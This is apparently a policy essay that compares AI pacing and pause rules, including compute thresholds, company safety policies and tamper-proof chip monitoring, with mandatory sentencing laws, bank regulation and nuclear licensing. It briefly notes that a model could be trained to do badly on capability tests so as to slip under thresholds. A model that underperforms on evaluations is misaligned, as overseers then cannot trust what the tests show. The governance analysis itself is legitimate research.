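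A regulator could also change the limit as it learns. According to Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) showed that when it is uncertain how society will learn of a technology's dangers, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning the best result a regulator can count on however the learning goes. Several of the proposals are adaptive. An agency could lengthen Amodei's waiting period, and Lifland and colleagues would adjust the minimum compute shares as measured capabilities rose. IFP, a Washington think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research and encourage companies that crossed one to move resources to other work, such as serving customers.

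The mathematical result favors an official who responds correctly to evidence. A real official might also relax the limit because of lobbying or fear of a rival. And a plan that was best when the government announced it may no longer seem worth carrying out when the time comes.

Computer chips could enforce safety rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could prove to outsiders, without revealing trade secrets, how the owner had used the chip. It could also refuse work that broke a rule. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could destroy the chip.

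If loss of control seemed close, states could use such chips to guarantee for a limited period that they would not train models beyond existing capabilities. The simplest version is a limit on training compute. The chips would block any larger training run, which would make the commitment binding.

How firmly the chips bind their owner depends on who can change the rules they enforce. Petrie and colleagues describe options ranging from the owner alone to a group of states acting together. An owner who can change the rules alone is held only by its own promise. If several states must agree to a change, no single state can release itself, but together they can still release themselves by agreement.

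The chips might also have to install an update about every three months to keep working. South Africa's temporary minimum sentences would have lapsed without renewal, whereas the chips would stop working if nobody issued an update. Whoever controlled the updates would therefore have great power over the chips' owner.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is technically feasible, but early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. A chip can count operations more easily than it can measure a model's capabilities, since a developer might train the model to do badly on tests. A fixed limit on operations would also allow more capable models as methods improved, like the compute thresholds in state law. The states could prevent this by lowering the limit during the commitment, but they would have to agree on each change.

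## Did fixed rules outlast discretion?

The pacing proposals of 2026 have not yet taken effect, but we can see how long older rules lasted. The table compares eight sentencing laws with four policies, or series of policies, that one official or company could change alone. A major loosening means a repeal, an amendment or a court ruling that stopped the rule from applying to many cases it had covered. The intervals are rounded.

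| Rule | Who bound whom | Trigger | Who measured it | Time to major loosening | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drug minimums, 1951 | Congress bound judges | Drug conviction and earlier ones | Courts, on the prosecutor's charge | 19 years: repeal | One minimum, for large drug enterprises |
| Federal drug minimums, 1986 | Congress bound judges | Drug weight | Prosecutors, then judges or juries | 8 years: safety valve; 24: crack weights | Most of the minimums |
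| New York drug law, 1973 | Legislature bound judges and prosecutors | Class of drug felony | Prosecutors and grand juries | Under 3 years: plea bargains; 31: life sentences | Prison terms for the worst drug felonies |
| Michigan gun law, 1977 | Legislature bound judges | Gun during a felony | Judges and juries | None in nearly 50 years | The whole law |
| California three strikes, 1994 | Legislature and voters bound judges, prosecutors and later legislatures | Earlier serious felonies | Prosecutors and courts | 2 years: *Romero*; 18: public vote | Doubled terms; life for a serious third felony |
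| Oregon Measure 11, 1994 | Voters bound judges and later legislatures | Listed crime | Courts, on the prosecutor's charge | 3 years: exceptions | Most of the minimums |
| English automatic life sentence, 1997 | Parliament bound judges | Second serious offense | Courts | 3 years: *Offen*; 6: repeal | Different sentences for dangerous offenders |
| South African minimums, 1998 | Parliament bound judges | Listed crime | Courts | 3 years: *Malgas* | The minimums, with a wide exception |
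| Federal charging memoranda, 2003–2025 | Attorneys general bound prosecutors | Provable offense, or a defendant's record | Prosecutors | 2 to 7 years: replacement | The latest memorandum |
| AI executive order, 2023 | President bound developers | 10²⁶ operations | Developers | 15 months: revocation | The same threshold in state laws |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Company bound itself | Capability threshold | Anthropic | 13 months: wider competitor clause; 29: withdrawal | Duties to delay in some situations |
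| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Company bound itself | Rated level of risk | OpenAI | 16 months: rewriting | A duty to halt at Critical |

The table omits the AI laws of the American states and the European Union because their duties for frontier developers have applied for 16 months at most.

### Statutes and policies

Measured by the time to their first loosening, statutes did not last much longer than executive or company policies. Courts and legislators loosened five of the eight sentencing laws within about three years. Companies loosened the three AI policies after 13 to 16 months, and the charging memoranda lasted between about two and seven years. A larger difference might be expected because later administrations can easily change a president's executive orders, as Thrower (2017) points out in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*. A company can change its own policy just as easily.

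Legislators repealed only two of the eight sentencing laws, the federal minimums of 1951 and the English life sentence, while the executive order and Anthropic's promise were both gone within 30 months. Comparing rules at the same age is fairer. The oldest AI policy, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, was a little over three years old in December 2026. At that age, all eight sentencing laws were still in force, though five had already been weakened. Legislators usually change a statute by bargaining over one part of it, whereas a president or a board can drop a whole policy at once.

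Statutes did not always outlast executive policies. New York's legislators removed the ban on unsafe releases from the RAISE Act nine months after passing it, before it had bound anyone. John Ashcroft's 2003 charging memorandum lasted nearly seven years, until Eric Holder replaced it in 2010, longer than England's automatic life sentence, which Parliament repealed after six. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) reports that about 75 percent of executive orders have never been revoked by a president.

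Some of those orders may have survived because they no longer mattered. But Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents were about 9 percentage points less likely to revoke an order that moved, released or reassigned government property or staff. A successor cannot, for example, make released secrets secret again. Orders that work only while officials keep enforcing them are most at risk when the presidency changes party. The AI order's reporting duty depended on such enforcement, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

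Statutes may also last for reasons that have little to do with their legal form. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that a group strong enough to win a statute is usually strong enough to defend it later. A weaker group settles for an executive order, then cannot protect it from the next president. Statutes would then outlast orders even if both were equally easy to undo. AI safety rules could fit this account, since supporters of SB 1047 could not get it past a veto and had to rely largely on companies' promises.

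Foster's main example is a policy that continued to have an effect after it was withdrawn. Under President Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that state law allowed. Jeff Sessions rescinded those memoranda in January 2018, but two years later the department had not visibly resumed enforcement. Foster argues that this was because the policy had given the industry time to grow strong enough to defend itself. The AI order also had a lasting effect, because California and New York wrote its threshold into their own laws.

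### Survival on paper and force in use

A rule can remain law but decide few cases. Detroit's courts almost stopped applying Michigan's 20-year drug minimum, and California's judges often disregarded strikes, though the text of neither law changed. In *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, Stuntz (2001) argues that the definitions of crimes mostly serve to empower prosecutors, "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers," so a criminal code is a poor guide to who goes to prison.

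Rules do not necessarily weaken with age. Michigan's two-year gun sentence still kept people in prison decades after judges had worked around it, and federal minimums bound about the same share of defendants in 2025 as in 2010. Age seems to matter less than how far a penalty exceeds what local officials think a crime deserves and whether those officials control whether it is triggered. In many rows of the table, the people who measured the trigger also had an interest in the result, as federal prosecutors do with drug weights and Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models.

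A short-lived rule can also change behavior. Anthropic's policy led the company to build stronger safeguards against biological misuse, although the pause the policy provided for was never required.

### Exceptions and repeal

Six of the eight sentencing laws began to weaken when lawmakers or judges created or widened an exception or some other way to avoid the rule. Congress added the safety valve 16 years before it raised the amounts of crack that trigger minimum sentences. California's judges regained the power to disregard strikes 16 years before voters narrowed the law, and English judges widened their exception three years before Parliament repealed the automatic life sentence. Similarly, Anthropic widened its competitor clause 16 months before it withdrew its commitment to pause.

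But of those six laws, only the English one was repealed outright. Exceptions can help a rule survive by removing the cases that are hardest to defend. South Africa's minimums survived a constitutional challenge partly because judges could depart from them, and Parliament later made them permanent. In *Sentencing in America, 1975–2025*, Tonry (2013) notes that almost all mandatory minimum and three-strikes laws were still in effect, even though researchers had repeatedly shown that they failed to achieve their goals. Tonry writes that most of the reforms after 2000 had "nibbled at the edges."

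Some exceptions make a rule more useful to the people who enforce it. Barkow (2005) observes in *Administering Crime* that a harsh sentence with no reduction for cooperation could leave prosecutors with nothing to offer a defendant. The 1986 Act avoided this problem by including an exception for defendants who assisted the government, so the exception was not a sign of retreat from the mandatory minimums.

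The Boggs Act is the clearest counterexample. In 1956 Congress made the act's minimum sentences harder to avoid, and in 1970 it repealed almost all the drug minimums in a single act. President Trump likewise revoked the AI order without first adding exceptions.

### Why the minimums were hard to repeal

A federal repeal must usually pass committees and floor votes in both chambers, win 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and get the president's signature. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bill faces five such hurdles and has a 70 percent chance at each. If the chances are independent, it has about a 17 percent chance of clearing all five (0.7⁵).

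Major repeals are rare. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) counts 89 from 1877 to 2012, or about two every three years. They become more common when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports that repeal is also more likely once voters have removed the coalition that passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically. By contrast, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on the 1970 repeal, and no senator voted against the Senate's version.

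These hurdles make it hard to repeal any statute, but also to pass a new one. Congress nevertheless wrote and passed the 1986 minimums in about three months. *The First Step Act and the Brutal Timidity of Criminal Law Reform* says the federal sentencing laws of the 1980s passed "quickly and overwhelmingly." The number of hurdles cannot explain why strict laws passed so much more easily than repeals did.

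Barkow finds an explanation in who lobbies. When an agency limits pollution, factory owners have money, organization and a shared reason to resist. Longer sentences fall on future defendants, few of whom expect to be caught. When Barkow wrote, nearly every state barred prisoners from voting. Judges disagree with one another about sentencing and can't offer politicians votes or money.

Prosecutors are much better placed to influence criminal law. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee said in a survey that paid lobbyists played little part in ordinary criminal law, where only the Justice Department was "a regular player." Longer sentences make a trial riskier for the defendant, which critics call a "trial tax," and make a guilty plea easier to obtain. As Barkow points out, this gives prosecutors reason to seek higher maximum sentences than they think a crime deserves. The Cato Institute's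 *Mandatory minimum sentencing provisions under federal law* describes how prosecutors can increase the defendant's risk by dividing one criminal episode into several charges, each with its own mandatory term.

Elected officials also risk more by shortening sentences than by leaving them too long, because a violent crime by a released prisoner makes the news and excessive sentences do not. In *Prisoners of Politics*, Barkow (2020) argues that legislators set penalties in a panic, with the worst offenders in mind, and that politics then makes those penalties very hard to revisit. In 1984, 82 percent of Americans thought courts were not harsh enough, and 68 percent still thought so in 2000. Many voters now oppose mandatory minimums, but Ehrett notes that they can still want politicians who are tough on crime. Polls that favor repeal therefore do little to reassure legislators who expect attack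 advertisements.

Officials who do not face voters have sometimes acted differently. The Sentencing Commission reduced its recommended crack sentences in 2007 and later compared prisoners released early under the change with similar prisoners who had served their full terms. After five years, it found no statistically significant difference in reoffending. Barkow, who later served on the commission, recalls that this evidence persuaded its four Democrats and three Republicans to vote unanimously for shorter recommended sentences for all drugs. More than 30,000 prisoners had their sentences reduced, by an average of about 25 months. Only Congress could change the statutory minimums.

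Insulation from politics does not always help. In the 2005 study, Barkow found that the most influential sentencing commissions had close ties to legislators. State legislatures often softened harsh proposals when a commission showed them how many new prison places they would have to pay for.

### Binding a later legislature

American courts hold that one legislature cannot bind its successors by ordinary statute. In 1879, for example, the Supreme Court held that an Ohio law could not fix a county seat permanently. Voters, rather than legislatures, adopted the two-thirds rules that protected sentencing laws in California and Oregon.

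In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue for abandoning this principle. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds rule and then the ban, so the rule must also apply to its own repeal. They argue that the law would then be logically sound and could be useful. For instance, lenders might charge a government less interest if its successors could not cancel the debt by a simple majority.

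Their strongest argument is that legislatures already limit what later ones can do. Under a sunset clause, a later legislature must act to keep a law, just as under entrenchment it needs more than a simple majority to repeal one. Earlier legislatures also have more power in practice, because inertia keeps their choices in place.

McGinnis and Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), object that a statute later majorities cannot change works like part of the Constitution, which has its own amendment procedure. Posner and Vermeule reply that this procedure covers changes to the Constitution's text, not ordinary legislation. That may answer the legal objection, but not the democratic one. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes a trade-off between predictable law and the wishes of the majority. For example, if Congress had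 been able to entrench the 1986 Act, a simple majority could not have corrected its 100-to-1 ratio, which nobody had explained.

Entrenchment also does little to stop circumvention. Posner and Vermeule accept that a later majority could redefine "bicycle" or order the park police to ignore cyclists, though they think interpreters can deal with such tricks as they do under other laws. But Oregon's two-thirds rule did not stop prosecutors from charging lesser crimes.

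In the table, formal protection made little visible difference. Oregon's legislators reached a two-thirds vote in about three years, while Michigan's gun law has lasted nearly 50 years without such protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which relies on legal barriers to change, from functional entrenchment, in which political arrangements have a similar effect. The federal minimums had only functional entrenchment, and Anthropic's pause had neither kind. Posner and Vermeule mention that corporations can require a supermajority of the board for some decisions, but Anthropic's board can amend the safety policy without one.

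### How much twelve cases can show

These sentencing laws are in the table because they are famous, and several became famous because people fought over them or evaded them. A minimum that courts applied for decades without complaint would have attracted fewer researchers. The cases are also not fully independent, since voters in California and Oregon acted on the same day in 1994 and several of the charging memoranda followed a change of president.

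The intervals depend on what counts as a loosening. If court rulings did not count, California's first loosening would come after 18 years instead of two, England's after six instead of three, and South Africa would have had none in 28 years. Statutes would then look far more durable than policies from the start.

The AI policies are too new to show how such rules usually end. Three years after the Boggs Act, Congress had not loosened it and was about to make it harsher, and within three years of the 1986 Act it had extended that law to conspiracies. An observer at either time would have had no reason to expect the 1970 repeal or the 1994 safety valve.

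## Where the comparison with AI developers fails

Researchers have mostly looked to other dangerous industries for lessons about frontier AI. Koessler and Schuett, for example, reviewed risk assessment methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Sentencing is a less obvious source, but it offers decades of fixed rules and good data on how officials applied them. However, courts differ from AI companies in ways that weaken some of the lessons from sentencing and strengthen others.

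### Who has to obey

Legislators write a mandatory minimum, prosecutors and judges apply it, and defendants serve the sentence. A company with a voluntary safety policy writes the rule itself, decides whether a model has triggered it and bears the loss if it has. The nearest equivalent in criminal justice is an attorney general's charging memorandum, which the same office can withdraw at any time, although an attorney general does not lose money by following it.

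Courts also have two opposing sides. Prosecutors who pushed crack weights above 280 grams wanted the ten-year minimum to apply, and defense lawyers had a strong reason to contest those weights. When a developer tests its own model, some staff may believe the model has crossed a threshold, but usually nobody has the job of arguing for that conclusion. Whoever controls a trigger is therefore probably more likely to use it for their own ends in a company than in a courtroom.

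A statute such as California's SB 53 is closer to the sentencing laws, because legislators are binding someone else. But it binds the developer rather than the official who enforces it, so it resembles the ban on selling drugs more than the minimum sentence for selling them. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework but doesn't have to. A true counterpart of the mandatory minimum would require a regulator to stop a model that had reached a trigger, but the bills before Congress mostly leave that choice to officials. If Congress imposed such a requirement, the studies of reluctant judges and prosecutors would become much more relevant.

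### The cost of a mistake

An unjust minimum sentence harms one person and their family. Later officials can shorten it, as the Sentencing Commission's changes did for more than 30,000 drug prisoners, though they cannot give back the years already served. By contrast, a missed danger in an AI model could be impossible to correct.

A needless pause does harm too. In Gan's scenario, the policy of its type that meets both the risk ceiling and the deadline with the least loss of value devotes all computing power to safety research for the first seven and a half months. Customers would lose about half the value of the service over the first two years, and 4.1 percent over five years.

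Whether a crude rule is better than case-by-case judgment depends on how the harm from needless pauses compares with the harm from letting dangerous models through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers must decide whether to pause for each of 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. Under a crude rule, they pause for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the safe ones. Experts who judge each model separately pause for only 10 percent of the safe models, but commercial pressure leads them to pause for only 70 percent of the dangerous ones.

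| | Crude rule | Case-by-case judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless pauses | 38 | 9.5 |
| Missed dangers | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total cost if a missed danger is 5 times as bad as a needless pause | 40.5 | 17 |
| Total cost if it is 100 times as bad | 88 | 159.5 |

The crude rule leads to more than three times as many mistakes, but it is still better if a missed danger is more than 28.5 times as bad as a needless pause. In sentencing, the ratio is probably much lower. Giving a major dealer too short a term does real harm, but it is hard to see how that could be 28 times as bad as wrongly imprisoning a courier for ten years. So a kind of rule that works badly for drug crimes could be right for dangerous models.

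That conclusion depends on people following the rule. If developers learned to keep models just below the trigger, so that the rule stopped only 75 percent of the dangerous ones, the rule's weighted errors would total 163 at the higher ratio (38 + 1.25 × 100), slightly more than judgment's. The evidence on circumvention in sentencing therefore matters even where the calculation favors a crude rule.

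The example also assumes that pausing is safe. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a limit on capability research that stretches development from 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. Nobody knows whether these figures are realistic, but they show that a strict rule can do harm if it applies too late.

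### The number of cases

In fiscal 2025, 13,926 federal cases carried a mandatory minimum. A fault in the law that affected one case in twenty would have appeared about 700 times that year. If frontier developers made ten decisions about thresholds in a year, a fault that common would have a 60 percent chance of not appearing at all (0.95¹⁰). Tuttle needed tens of thousands of crack cases to show that recorded drug weights changed when the law did, and no comparable study of AI thresholds will be possible for a long time.

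Kaplow's reasoning about the effort of writing detailed rules counts against them when there are few cases. With ten decisions a year, outside experts could examine each one closely, which no one could do for every drug case. But having so few cases also removes a check on judgment. Researchers found racial disparities in charging by comparing many similar defendants. If a developer judged its own models too leniently, no such pattern would appear, because there would be too few similar models to compare.

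Few cases also mean that ambiguities last longer, because courts have fewer chances to settle what a rule means.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

Compute thresholds become outdated in a way that drug weights do not, and a test of an AI model can become too easy within a year or two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute needed to pretrain a language model as a proxy that failed, and argues that any threshold written into law must be open to change. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, likewise calls for a regulator flexible enough to keep requirements from becoming rigid.

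This difference weakens the case for rules that are hard to amend. Supporters of California's three-strikes law wanted its text to survive changes in public opinion, and it kept having roughly the effect they intended as long as the text stayed the same, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year.

The sentencing record still gives reason to worry about who can change the rules. Anthropic revised its threshold for research automation in April and July 2026 and gave technical reasons both times. Those reasons may have been good, but a company that can update a threshold can also set it so high that its models never meet it. A legislature faces a similar problem when it lets an agency adjust a threshold, although the agency does not sell the models.

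### Competition

A developer that pauses to obey a safety rule may lose customers and its technical lead to competitors, a risk that judges who impose long sentences don't face. The sentencing laws therefore don't show whether a rule can last when obeying it helps a competitor, and their survival is a poor reason to expect a company's promise to last. A national statute reduces this problem by binding all the developers in a country.

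A national law cannot bind foreign developers. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the leader would still be ahead after a mandatory delay of six months, but not after one of two years. Foreign competition therefore limits how long a fixed rule can make developers wait, but it does not rule out such a rule. Competition within the country may be much closer, which is another reason to bind all its companies by the same rule.

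Rivals can also help enforce a rule. When Detroit's lawyers and judges arranged "wired trials," the defendant was happy with the result, and most prosecutors put up with it. By contrast, a developer that secretly broke a law would gain an advantage over its competitors, who would have good reason to report it if they found out. A pause might also encourage others to act. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, it would have credibly signalled that it considered the danger serious, and might have helped bring about joint action.

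### Why people evade rules

Many of the officials who evaded mandatory minimums did so because they thought the sentences were unjust, whereas developers may evade safety rules for profit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

One reply is that the motive makes little difference, because people will evade any rule whose consequences they don't accept. Some evidence supports this. Detroit's judges avoided the gun sentence most openly where it was far above the usual penalty, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met only after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. In both cases, people seem to have been more willing to find the fact that triggered the rule when the consequences were smaller. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic's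 technology had also advanced.

The two motives can also be hard to separate. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that pausing alone would leave the least careful companies to set the pace, but a company with a lot to lose would also want to believe it. Prosecutors did not always act out of mercy either. They sometimes gave large suppliers shorter sentences because the suppliers had more information to trade.

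Motive affects which cases escape a rule. An official who cares about justice will try hardest to spare the people whose punishment would be most excessive, and so corrects some of the rule's mistakes. But a developer that cares about profit will try hardest to avoid pausing its most valuable models, which are often the most capable and therefore the ones a safety rule most needs to cover.

This difference also affects how lawmakers should respond to evasion. They can make a minimum sentence easier for judges to accept by shortening it or adding an exception. If they weakened a safety rule until developers no longer wanted to evade it, they might get more honest reports but would get less protection. Outside testing and penalties larger than the gain from cheating are better suited to a company that evades for profit. The reply is right about why evasion happens, but the same remedies may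 not work.

### Banks and central banks

American banking law has a closer counterpart to the mandatory minimum than AI law does. Since 1991, Congress has required regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, runs down. *Bank Supervision*, a review from earlier that year, found that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. A related law for credit unions allows exceptions. When a credit union's capital becomes critically low, the U.S. Code gives the regulator 90 days to appoint a conservator or liquidating agent, or to document why another action would work better.

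The results for banks were disappointing. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the financial crisis that began in 2007, in which more than 300 banks failed. Every failed bank that had gone through the mandatory procedure for low capital still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, and these losses were similar, as a share of assets, to those at failed banks that had not gone through it. According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve's supervision chief conceded to the auditors that the procedure did not prevent losses, but said it helped regulators act consistently and close failing banks promptly.

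The main fault was in the trigger, a bank's capital, which is fairly easy to measure but often falls only after the bank's loans, earnings or management have gone wrong. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at similar banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended that Congress add earlier triggers based on unsafe practices, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. Discretion did no better, since regulators had noticed problems at Silicon Valley Bank years before it failed and had been free to act sooner. An accurate but late trigger would be of little use against an AI danger that may be irreversible.

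A voluntary safety policy has more in common with central banking than with mandatory sentencing. In August 2013, the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its record-low interest rate until unemployment fell to 7 percent, unless one of three exceptions applied, such as a forecast of high inflation. Carney, the Bank's governor, explained that it chose unemployment because the measures were reliable and well understood. The Bank did not expect unemployment to fall to 7 percent until 2016, but within six months it was forecasting that this would happen almost at once. According to The Independent, Carney then introduced a new phase of guidance and said interest rates could stay low.

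The Bank did not break its word, because 7 percent was a threshold for reconsidering the rate and did not oblige the Bank to raise it, as the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, had pointed out. But it had to rewrite its guidance within months, even though it had no profits at stake and had chosen a well-measured trigger that it could not manipulate. A quick revision by an AI company is therefore weak evidence of bad faith and better evidence that forecasts are a poor basis for long promises.

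### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear power plants operate under legally binding if-then rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, an operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut down the reactor and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. If equipment falls below the minimum needed for safe operation, the operator must shut down or take a remedial action that its license allows. As in AI, the rules bind companies that lose money by stopping, and the worst accidents are rare but extremely serious.

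The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) describes an emergency exception to the rule. The NRC may let a reactor keep running for a short time if the problem was unforeseen and a shutdown would bring no safety benefit. The operator must show that the exception causes no net increase in risk, and the NRC need not grant it. One measure of the added risk is the increase in the yearly chance of core damage multiplied by the length of the exception in years. If a fault raised that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 for a hundredth of a year, the added risk would be 4 in 10 million.

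The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 of these exceptions for 2003 and two for 2025, along with a few refusals. They have not become common enough to undermine the rule. The main difference from an AI developer's competitor clause is that an outside body decides each request and publishes the result.

The system failed badly at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, after another reactor developed cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or show that they were safe without an inspection. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait until the plant refueled the following March. The plant's license allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, and all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks and leaks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut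 the plant down.

The NRC never issued the order. It believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting down the reactor. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), it also had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown and used guidance meant for license changes. It underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor's six-inch steel lid, leaving a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the cooling water.

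FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak had been about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin was one gallon a minute, 40 times too high to reveal this one. The stricter ban on any leakage through the boundary was the right rule, but the NRC could not prove that FirstEnergy had broken it and let the reactor run. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when its biology tests could neither establish nor rule out a danger, but it chose caution.

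The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, as ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports. The commissioners unanimously rejected this finding (NRC, 2003). GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable because the NRC had not properly documented its reasons. If the inspector general was right, a regulator can come to share a company's reluctance to stop operating even when it has no stake in the profits.

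Aviation also resembles AI in some ways, and researchers have borrowed its practice of requiring a structured argument that a system is safe. But airlines fly so often that regulators have a long record of faults to learn from, as sentencing researchers have court cases. Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison for laws that would limit what developers may do, because it combines a profitable activity, a duty to stop and a danger that is hard to measure because there have been few accidents. It is less useful for understanding rapid change and foreign rivals. The Davis-Besse reactor was still useful after being closed for two years, whereas an AI model that a developer held back for that long would probably be obsolete.
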